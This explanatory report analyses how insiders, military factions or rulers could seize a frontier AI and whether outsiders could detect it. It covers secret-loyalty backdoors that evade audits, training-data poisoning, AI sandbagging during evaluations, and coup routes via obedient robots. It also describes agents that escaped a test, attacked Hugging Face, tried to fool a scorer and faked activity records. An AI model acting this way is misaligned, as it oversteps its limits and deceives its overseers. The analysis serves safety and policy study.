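# Seizure of a rival's AI by insiders, a military faction or a would-be autocrat, and whether it justifies outside intervention

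## What does it mean to seize a rival's AI, and why would outsiders care?

An AI system is seized when people who are not entitled to control it gain effective control by force, stealth, theft or abuse of office. A seizure matters to other countries because governments that distrust one another may still tolerate each other's most advanced AI, and that tolerance depends largely on who controls it.

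Suppose one state has an AI well ahead of anyone else's. A rival state has missiles that can reach the data centre where the AI runs, but it has decided to tolerate the system. The government that runs the AI is cautious, and the two governments talk to each other. Then the rival's analysts learn that officers loyal to a single general may have taken over the data centre. They do not know whether the officers really control it, whether they can operate the AI, or what they want it for.

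The government in this story is the lawful controller, meaning the government, company or office entitled to direct the AI before the seizure. The general and his officers are the captor, the person or group that gains control through the seizure. The rival is an outsider, a state or company that neither owns the system nor takes part in the seizure but could suffer from it. Who is "entitled" depends on a country's own law or a company's own rules, not on anyone's character. If a reformer with gentler plans takes the AI from a dictator who lawfully controls it, that is still a seizure, though neighbouring states may be relieved by it.

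The hard case arises when an outsider accepts the AI under its lawful controller but would not accept it under the captor. An outsider who objects to anyone having the system objects to the AI programme itself, and a seizure adds little to that objection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are mostly concerned with this broader objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a rival's vastly more powerful AI threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. They therefore expect states to sabotage any such project, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

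Outsiders may be able to tolerate a rival's AI now even if they would find it intolerable under a general. One could object that the AI is perhaps intolerable already, since nobody can promise that no general will ever take it. But tolerating it means only that living with it looks better than attacking it, and a small chance of a bad captor may not change that judgment, even if an actual seizure would.

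### Why a change of hands matters abroad

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes state power by relying on advanced AI instead of these people. One element is what Forethought calls singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one leader or small group ahead of law and institutions.

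Seizing an AI and seizing a state are separate acts, but plotters might seize an AI to take over the country, or take over the country and gain control of the AI as a result.

Forethought writes mainly about the country that suffers the coup, but gives two reasons for alarm elsewhere. First, very fast AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all the others, so whoever staged a coup there could in effect take control of the rest of the world. Such dominance is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could stop its holder from getting its way. Forethought names the United States as the country at the frontier in 2025 and China as a possible successor. Second, the new rulers might stay in power indefinitely, with AI systems pursuing the rulers' goals long into the future.

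All this assumes AI much more capable than what existed when Forethought published, and the worst scenarios also assume that one country is far ahead. If several countries are close together, whoever seizes one country's AI gains a dangerous tool but not control of the world. That may still be enough to frighten other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that deterrence works only while destabilising AI stays with "rational actors", and that it loses much of its value if "extremist factions" acquire large numbers of AI chips. They are thinking of smuggling, but a faction that seized a working data centre would get the chips at once, along with whatever was running on them.

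There is a plainer worry too. Whatever understanding the outsider had reached, it had reached with somebody else.

### Three kinds of captor

Forethought expects the danger to come mostly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Outsiders should also consider company staff below the leadership, since an engineer or a system administrator may hold the necessary permissions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, counts insiders among the main threats, along with states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents.

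Company insiders know how the system works and may already have the passwords, but they have no army. A military or security faction can take a building by force but may then have nobody who can retrain a model. A head of state who abuses a lawful office may need neither force nor theft, because the people who run the system are used to obeying him.

A would-be autocrat who already controls the AI lawfully is the hardest captor to identify, because he can become a captor without anyone new taking control. Anthropic, an AI developer, tries to draw the line in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave. If thieves take the model, or a group inside Anthropic bypasses the company's official processes, Anthropic writes that the people giving orders "are no longer legitimate" and that the model should stop supporting their efforts to oversee and correct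 it. For judging bids for power in general, the company suggests asking whether people widely recognise the process as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check the result, and whether it is happening openly.

These tests work well for the rogue employee and the mutinous colonel, but they give an unclear answer for the head of state. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first, officials resign in protest, and the judiciary lets him proceed. Whether that is a seizure is a question of constitutional law, and the country's own lawyers would disagree about it. An outsider would have to answer it from abroad while weighing responses that include missile strikes.

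### What there is to take

A frontier AI system, one of the most capable of its time, has several parts, and the central one is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. A study of AI security by the American research organisation RAND (2024) singles out the weights because they embody nearly everything the developer spent money on, including data, research and training runs that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the weights can skip all of that spending and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning its structure before training, which may be possible to infer from the weights.

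Computing power means specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. Running a model on a small scale is cheap, with RAND citing an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. But a captor who wants to run thousands or millions of copies as a workforce needs a great many working chips. The chips need electricity and cooling, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues list power plants and cooling systems among a saboteur's possible targets.

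The staff matter too, because they hold much of the knowledge behind algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. In a later report, RAND ranks such insights among the most strategically valuable assets in the field. A captor can lock engineers in but is less certain to get good work out of them, and will need them less as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

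The last part is the access controls, which are the passwords, keys and approval rules that determine who may instruct, retrain, copy or switch off the model.

Controlling the system means being able to decide what it does and to stop others from overriding those decisions. That takes some combination of these parts, and people can hold a few of them without having control. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, in April 2026 through a contractor's access. If the account is right, the group could use the model but did not control it, and Anthropic could presumably shut them out. The general in the data centre might possess every machine but have no working password, so he could turn the system off but not direct it. An administrator with the right credentials might control it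 from another city without any soldiers.

The model's own behaviour also matters. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests in which eight frontier models from different laboratories were placed inside organisations and reported to a human supervisor. The models took actions that served the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the organisation's expense. Office settings differ greatly from a coup, but the finding suggests that a captor who took the supervisor's place might get a fair amount of cooperation before retraining the model.

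### How an AI differs from a warhead

The obvious comparison is with a nuclear weapon in danger of changing hands, and it breaks down in several places.

A thief who copies an AI's model weights leaves the original in place, so the lawful controller may go on using it without suspecting anything. A stolen warhead, by contrast, can be found missing in a count. The owner of a seized AI may therefore lose only exclusive control of it. Getting the system back doesn't undo that loss, since the captor may have put copies elsewhere. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which offers some protection because unauthorised copying is easier to notice or block than the theft of a few documents.

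The second difference is that a captor can try to change how an AI behaves, whereas a warhead does the same thing for whoever can set it off. Training gives a model dispositions, which may include refusing to help with a coup, but someone with the weights and the means to retrain the model can try to replace them. Anthropic wants its models to withhold support from illegitimate controllers. Training them to do so might slow a captor down, but it seems unlikely to stop one who has time, chips and competent engineers. RAND considers abuse of a model without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights.

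Banerjee and Aarne borrow a scheme from computer security that helps distinguish these harms. Copying a model violates its confidentiality, secretly altering it violates its integrity, and disabling it violates its availability. A captor can do any one of these to an AI without doing the others, whereas stealing a warhead also deprives its owner of it.

Outsiders are least likely to notice alteration. Poisoned training examples can bias a model while leaving, in Banerjee and Aarne's words, "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". The extreme form is a secret loyalty, where someone deliberately gives an AI system a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small working examples. They retrained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage extreme and harmful acts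 on behalf of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views that would help him if acted on. The trained behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the trigger, and no more than 1 per cent of those about a different politician. In ordinary use the models behaved almost exactly as before.

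Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by conversation alone. Five standard techniques found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best detection rate was 17 per cent. Screening the training data did pick out the poisoned examples, though less precisely as the share of harmless material grew. The experiment shows that a change of aims can get past an auditor who can only talk to the finished model, and a foreign government would often have even less access. But the models were small and the loyalty was narrow, and Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme for a hidden master across many situations, so the experiment does not show that anybody could do this to a frontier system running a ministry or an army.

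Unlike a warhead, a captured AI can help its captor govern. It can write decrees, watch the opposition, design weapons and assist in its own retraining. The captor's position may therefore improve from week to week, which a mutineer who had seized a missile could not expect.

### When an outsider could act

Before any plot begins, the lawful controller still holds the AI system. An attack at this point would hit a government or company that has done nothing new, to prevent a seizure that may never happen. This is also when the outsider has the most time to make offers and give warnings.

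During the struggle, control of the AI is in dispute. Guards may hold the building while the plotters hold the passwords. An outsider can now help one side against the other, perhaps by passing on intelligence, but a missile strike that wrecked the data centre would take the AI from both.

The captor may not be secure immediately after the capture. A general who seizes the system may not have its engineers, and he may not yet have retrained it or copied the weights elsewhere. The chips and the power supply are still at a known location. How long the captor remains insecure depends on the kind of captor, and it could be hours for an insider who prepared well.

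Once the captor has a model and forces that obey him, and copies of the model in several places, the outsider faces an established hostile power with advanced AI. Destroying the original data centre may then accomplish little.

People often confuse preemptive and preventive attacks. An attacker strikes preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively to stop a danger that may arise later. If an outsider attacks before there is any plot to seize the AI, the attack is preventive. An attack during the struggle for control can look preemptive because something is about to happen, but that event is a change in who controls the AI. Unless the outsider has reason to think that the general will turn the AI on it at once, the attack is still preventive. The distinction matters a good deal in law and somewhat in deciding whether to strike.

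The four moments are easiest to tell apart when soldiers storm a building. A company insider working in secret could pass through the middle two without outsiders noticing, leaving foreign governments to believe that no plot had begun when the insider was already securely in control. If a head of state took over the system by decree, nobody at home or abroad might be able to say which day it changed hands.

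## How could insiders, officers or a ruler take control of an AI?

A plotter who can use AI in place of soldiers and officials has fewer people around him who might expose the plot. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains in detail how this could be done.

They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills that matter for taking power, including weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They estimate that an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if such systems needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

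### Doing without supporters

Singular loyalty gives a leader openly obedient AI workers in place of people who might refuse an order. In one of Forethought's examples, officials rush to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. The head of state need not have been planning a coup when he made his demand, since any leader would find obedient robots convenient and his role gave him a respectable reason to ask for them.

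An AI with a secret loyalty could let someone command an institution that he doesn't run. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. Today he would need skilled engineers to build the loyalty into a model, and one of them might talk. Once AI systems do the engineering, he could order the work without any other human knowing, then have each generation of models build the same loyalty into the next. By the time an army buys one of the later models, the original tampering may have happened several generations earlier.

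The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where one person or a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else can match. A plotter with such access can do without strategists, hackers and weapons engineers, any of whom could expose him. Forethought gives several reasons why access may narrow. Training runs are becoming too expensive for most companies, and by one estimate the largest will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Governments may also merge AI projects for security. Once AI speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months may have far more capable systems than its rivals. That company may keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its staff, but a chief executive or a head of state can still demand to use them. Either of them might also hide how capable the system is, particularly if it is secretly loyal to him and deliberately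 underperforms when others test it.

Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. AI systems that work as engineers and are loyal only to a chief executive will insert secret loyalties into the systems they build when he tells them to. A president with sole use of a superhuman AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether the robots he already has are loyal enough for a coup. An AI that secretly serves one person can help him as well as it can while giving his opponents bad advice.

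The two kinds of loyalty are most dangerous where AI already does much of the work of government or the army. Exclusive access can be dangerous even where it does not, because the plotter can use his AI to build or hack whatever he lacks.

### Nathan Reeves and Project Prometheus

Forethought combines all of this in a short story set in 2030. The US government puts frontier AI development and computing power under a single authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it with very broad powers. Nothing improper has happened yet, since his office entitles him to direct the work.

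After the project develops an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. This may still fall within his authority, but it removes everyone who could have noticed what he does next. As the systems approach superintelligence, he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

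When Reeves gives that order, he becomes a captor. The government entitled him to run its AI, and he has now taken it for himself. He used no force or stolen password, and no other human knows. His AI workforce builds the hidden loyalty into every new system, and each generation passes it on. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because Prometheus is so far ahead that nobody else can detect the loyalty. Soon the US military is using drones, tanks and communication networks that serve Reeves.

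Finally, when the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves stages a coup by ordering combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot countermand the order, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

A foreign government watching these events would have seen a lawful appointment, a lot of automation and some large arms purchases, all of which would have looked the same if Reeves had been loyal. It would have learned of the seizure only when the coup took place, and by then the captor was already secure. Some foreign governments might not object. The country that the President was about to confront might even be relieved at first, though probably not after considering who now commanded the American army.

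The plot depends on four conditions. There is only one project, no auditor has comparable tools, the military adopts the new systems quickly, and the systems really are loyal to Reeves. If any one were missing, somebody might well stop him.

### Getting hold of an army

Reeves got his army through secret loyalties in military systems, one of four routes that Forethought describes. Forethought thinks the time to catch such tampering may be long before any military buyer is involved. If the AI systems a company uses internally are already compromised, they could work hard to help their successors pass the army's tests.

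A flawed command structure gives a ruler the same result without any hidden tampering. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions and left human operators responsible for legality. To help prevent coups, a robot would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was legal, and commanders have understandable reasons to distrust such a machine. But a robot that always obeys will obey an order to occupy parliament. Even if robots check whether orders are lawful, a leader could use AI to draft justifications that they would accept.

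People who neither command military robots nor helped build them could still take control by hacking. This would require a large advantage in cyber capabilities. It would be easier if one AI project had designed most of the military's systems and reused the same software, because a few vulnerabilities would then give access to many machines. In Forethought's example, a president whose legislature opposes him hacks his own country's army, disabling some of its robots and using the others to impose martial law.

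These three routes all need an army that already relies on autonomous systems. The fourth is to build a new force in secret. Raising a private army has always been slow and conspicuous because it takes so many people, but a company with automated factories might do it quickly with hardly any. In Forethought's example, a company whose AI has replaced every employee owns a vast number of factories and has robots that can do almost any job. When the government tries to break up the company's monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make tiny drones to neutralise important officials. A head of state could do something similar by abusing procurement rules to equip a personal guard.

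Plotters do not need to control the entire army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could prevent other units from intervening. A partly automated army could therefore be vulnerable, and perhaps more confusing to defend, because loyal officers would have to work out which machines to trust.

### Taking a state with an AI, and an AI with a state

In these examples the plotters first gain control of an AI and then use it to take the state, which they can do even if the army still consists of people. Forethought imagines a military in which most personnel get strategic advice from the same AI system because it is the best. Some senior officers decide that the civilian government is about to compromise national security. They include the few people cleared to use the most advanced cyber tools, and they hack into the advice system. They need control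 of it only long enough to tell everyone at once, falsely, that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often work by appearing inevitable, so nobody puts up serious opposition.

Someone can also seize the state first and gain control of its AI as a result. A general who takes the capital with ordinary soldiers may inherit a national AI project, military systems that obey whoever is head of state, and legal powers over private AI companies. Forethought focuses on AI as a means to a coup, but its warning that a single national project would be a single point of failure applies here too. The general needs no technical skill before the coup, but afterwards he may hold office and still lack the passwords to the AI systems. This differs from the Reeves story for outsiders, because the coup is public while control of the AI may still be in dispute.

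Sometimes the two processes would be hard to separate. In another scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI under a new agency, and reserves a huge AI workforce for himself. He uses it to win elections by large margins and to watch and prosecute his opponents. Then he stages a devastating cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign state, and invokes emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature. By then the foreign state has long been involved, because it was falsely accused of the attack.

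Foreigners have a larger stake as well, because a coup in the leading AI country could end in control over the rest of the world, as Forethought warns. Forethought expects that one project's AI could do more military research in months than everyone else does in a decade, so whoever captured it might soon have weapons that no other country could counter. He would still need factories to turn designs into weapons before other countries reacted, and governments with nuclear weapons would resist him in the meantime.

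### The insider at an AI company

An insider, officer or ruler who plots to take control of an AI already has some access to it. Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because it lowers the model's test scores, whereas a subverted model can still do its job well.

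An insider doesn't need high rank to subvert a model in a simple way. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main method. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The same number worked for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). They also describe how a security researcher working alone, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which let users get round its safety restrictions. An employee who handles training data is better placed than an outsider, who has to hope that a company will collect his text. A backdoor is much more limited than a model that schemes for a hidden master, but it could be enough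 to disable a system at a chosen moment.

Companies can guard against an ordinary employee with access controls, logs that he cannot alter and programmes that watch for insider threats. These work much less well against a chief executive. Forethought points out that he can ask for unrestricted, unmonitored use of a model on the grounds that monitoring slows him down or creates legal liability. Employees would find it hard to refuse. He also influences how much computing power each project gets, so he can direct more of it to his own, and the people who would investigate him work for him. Forethought therefore regards senior executives as the most significant insider threat and wants security measures that work even against them.

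At present a chief executive needs other people. He probably can't retrain a frontier model himself, and the engineers who can might object, resign or go to the newspapers. The board of directors can also dismiss him.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

The board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tried this on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. OpenAI had an unusual structure in which the board of a non-profit controlled the commercial company, and investors could not replace the directors. The board had a clear case for acting, because its duty was to the non-profit's mission and not to shareholders, and directors cannot supervise a chief executive if they cannot rely on what he tells them.

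The board's opponents also had grounds for complaint, because it had given staff and investors almost no warning and only a vague explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire them all. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

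The dispute at OpenAI was over who should run the company, and nobody seized anything. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it lost because the staff could leave together and had jobs available elsewhere. Their departure would have left OpenAI with little more than its model weights and unpaid bills.

Employees had the power that Forethought expects automation to take away. If AI systems had been doing most of the research, a threat to resign would have counted for less, though it is less clear who would have gained. The board might have prevailed, since it could have replaced the chief executive and kept the company running. Or a chief executive with the passwords and a workforce that answered only to him might have ignored the board's decision. The outcome would have depended more on the access controls, because there would have been fewer people to persuade.

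### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about whether a company or a government decides what an AI may do. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms for military use that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

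On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would exclude it from defence work. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department formalised it in early March under two statutes.

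The department mainly argued that elected leaders and military commanders decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Thayer (2026) expressed the worry more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier reserving control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves commanders uncertain about what it will do.

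Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found the designation under one of the statutes unlawful. She noted that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and that Michael wrote on 4 March that "we are very close here".

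On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to the Associated Press report *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work that the department considered necessary and authorised. The judges did not dispute the California ruling. As RedState explains in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the statute in the California case refers to an "adversary", whereas the one in the Washington case covers "any person". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law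 does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, though the Washington ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant one, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

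For anyone worried about seizure, the most useful part of the case is the unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has installed it. The company can't see what the military asks the model to do, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage terms, which are only contractual. To change the model's behaviour, it would have to train a replacement, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use.

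If a faction captured the Pentagon's copy of Claude, Anthropic could not switch it off. The model would still refuse whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse, unless the faction found a way round that training. A plotter inside Anthropic could do nothing to copies already in service. He would have to tamper with a model before delivery, which is when Forethought thinks secret loyalties are most likely to be introduced.

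The government could drop the supplier, bar others from using it and threaten to compel its services. The courts could overrule the government but were wary of doing so. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. A ruler who abused his authority over AI in wartime might benefit from the same caution.

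### Reasons to doubt the danger

These scenarios assume AI that does not exist yet, such as robots that could replace an infantry battalion or an AI workforce that could run a ministry for one man. Evidence from 2026 suggests that current systems fall well short of this. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. The company had an interest in saying so, but it was also describing the limits of its own product to a large customer. Banerjee and Aarne, who had no part in the dispute, similarly judge that current models cannot yet scheme on behalf of someone who secretly controls them.

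Some of what a takeover would require already exists, though. Banerjee and Aarne consider simple backdoors feasible now, and developers have begun to restrict their most capable systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work and gave government partners access. Several agencies and companies can use the model, so access is not exclusive. Forethought itself recommends giving powerful cyber tools to defenders first. But restricting a system limits its use to a small group, and the officers who hacked the military's advice system in the scenario belonged to such a group.

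Competition between AI projects is a bigger obstacle for a plotter. If several companies have similar capabilities, one company's systems can monitor another's, auditors have tools good enough to find tampering, and no executive can expect to outmatch everyone else. Two competent rivals would have made things much harder for Reeves. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but thinks it remains serious with several, because executives and officials could still exploit their positions.

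Competition among AI companies protects a government against a plotter inside one of them, but the Pentagon dispute suggests that it also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that says no. When Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives, he told them that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A future ruler may replace a company for worse reasons. Outsiders can therefore rely more on rival projects to prevent a seizure by insiders than to prevent one by a ruler.

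Finally, a captor may not be able to control the AI he has taken. Even a lawful developer cannot fully predict a model's behaviour, and it is undisputed in the California case that language models can diverge from their developers' goals, especially when they act with little supervision. A captor would be retraining the system in a hurry, perhaps with few engineers and no one he trusted to check the result. He would probably not attempt a coup with an AI that was obviously disobedient. Forethought is more concerned about an AI that only appears to obey, because the coup might succeed at first and the AI might then take power from him.

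This should discourage a sensible plotter, but it doesn't do much to reassure other countries, because they might decide they could tolerate the general and then find that he isn't in charge either.

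## Could outsiders tell that a seizure had happened?

Outsiders would probably not be sure for the first few days whether a seizure had happened, and they might be confident about the wrong thing. They would need different evidence to answer each of three questions: whether control of the AI has changed hands, whether the new controller is entitled to it, and whether the new controller intends harm.

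Whether control of an AI has changed, whether the change was lawful, and whether the controller intends harm are separate questions. An election can lawfully change who controls an AI. Someone who seizes an AI may intend no harm abroad, while a lawful head of state who never lost control may be planning a war. A foreign government cares mostly about harm, but it asks about control and legitimacy because intentions are so hard to observe. A change of controller is at least an event that might leave traces.

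### What the signs could show

The table lists five signs that analysts abroad might look for. The entries are inferences from how armies and AI projects work, because there is no record of a faction capturing a frontier AI to check them against.

| Sign | Has control changed hands? | Is the new controller illegitimate? | Does the new controller intend harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops arrive at a data centre | Possibly, though they may be there to guard it | Depends on who sent them and under what authority | Unclear, unless other forces mobilise too |
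| Senior staff lose their jobs or disappear | Possibly, especially if they held the passwords | Depends on who had the right to dismiss them | Weak evidence, stronger if they had opposed military use |
| Computing use changes abruptly | Weak evidence, since every new training run does this | No evidence | Little evidence without knowing what the chips are doing |
| Insiders leak documents or warnings | Often the best evidence, if genuine | May reveal orders or legal objections | May reveal plans |
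| The model behaves differently | Possibly, though developers update models all the time | No evidence | Some evidence, if it starts attacking foreign systems |

Satellites can photograph soldiers, and a data centre's electricity use and waste heat are hard to hide. But a captor retraining a stolen model would use power in much the same way as a lawful developer training the next version. Leaks can reveal more because insiders see orders and access records. However, people who leak during a struggle for control usually favour one side, and documents are easier to fake than troop movements.

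Several signs together are more persuasive than one, but they can still mislead. For instance, a foreign analyst might have mistaken the turmoil at OpenAI after Sam Altman's dismissal for a seizure, when it was only a dispute over who should run the company.

A silent seizure, through copied weights or a secret loyalty, might produce none of these signs. Even the extra computing needed to build in a loyalty might go unnoticed among a large company's ordinary experiments. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that some human insiders have hidden their activities for decades. One of their examples is Robert Hanssen, who gave counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state while he was a senior official at the FBI, the agency responsible for catching spies.

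### Who attacked Hugging Face?

Even when an AI does something highly visible, outsiders may not know who is responsible. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents were running on. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions.

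Both guesses were wrong. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents had got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

OpenAI took several days to discover this. According to its technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI, which staff had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

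If the victim had been a foreign ministry whose analysts had traced the attack to OpenAI's servers by 17 July, OpenAI would have sincerely but wrongly denied involvement. The analysts might have suspected that a faction inside the company had taken control of the models, that a hacker was using its machines, or that an AI was malfunctioning. The stolen credentials and server name they found could have been the same in all three cases. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from a misaligned AI with privileged access "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by a human insider. They are writing about threats to an employer, but a foreign victim would have even less evidence.

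The two companies solved the problem quickly because each had half the evidence and was willing to share it. Hostile governments might not be willing to share theirs, and they would be under more pressure to act. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis (*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

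Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the same software for messages and as a route into the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of that software. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI owned the machines and could read the logs, advantages that an outsider looking for signs of a seizure would lack.

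### Working out what the agents wanted

Hugging Face also tried to infer the motive. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions, according to the fuller account that Schneier reproduced. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

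Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's records and reached a somewhat different conclusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers.

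That difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its systems either way. But investigators needed privileged access to find it. They spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Investigators of a suspected seizure would have no such record of a general's reasoning.

Even with this access, METR reports substantial limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked a record of what they were doing. The fakes that were found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that some agents had altered records after the fact. There was far too much material to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to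 AI agents, which made mistakes and might conceivably have misled them. These limits applied even though OpenAI cooperated. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A captor might need only hours to copy the weights elsewhere.

### What auditors could establish

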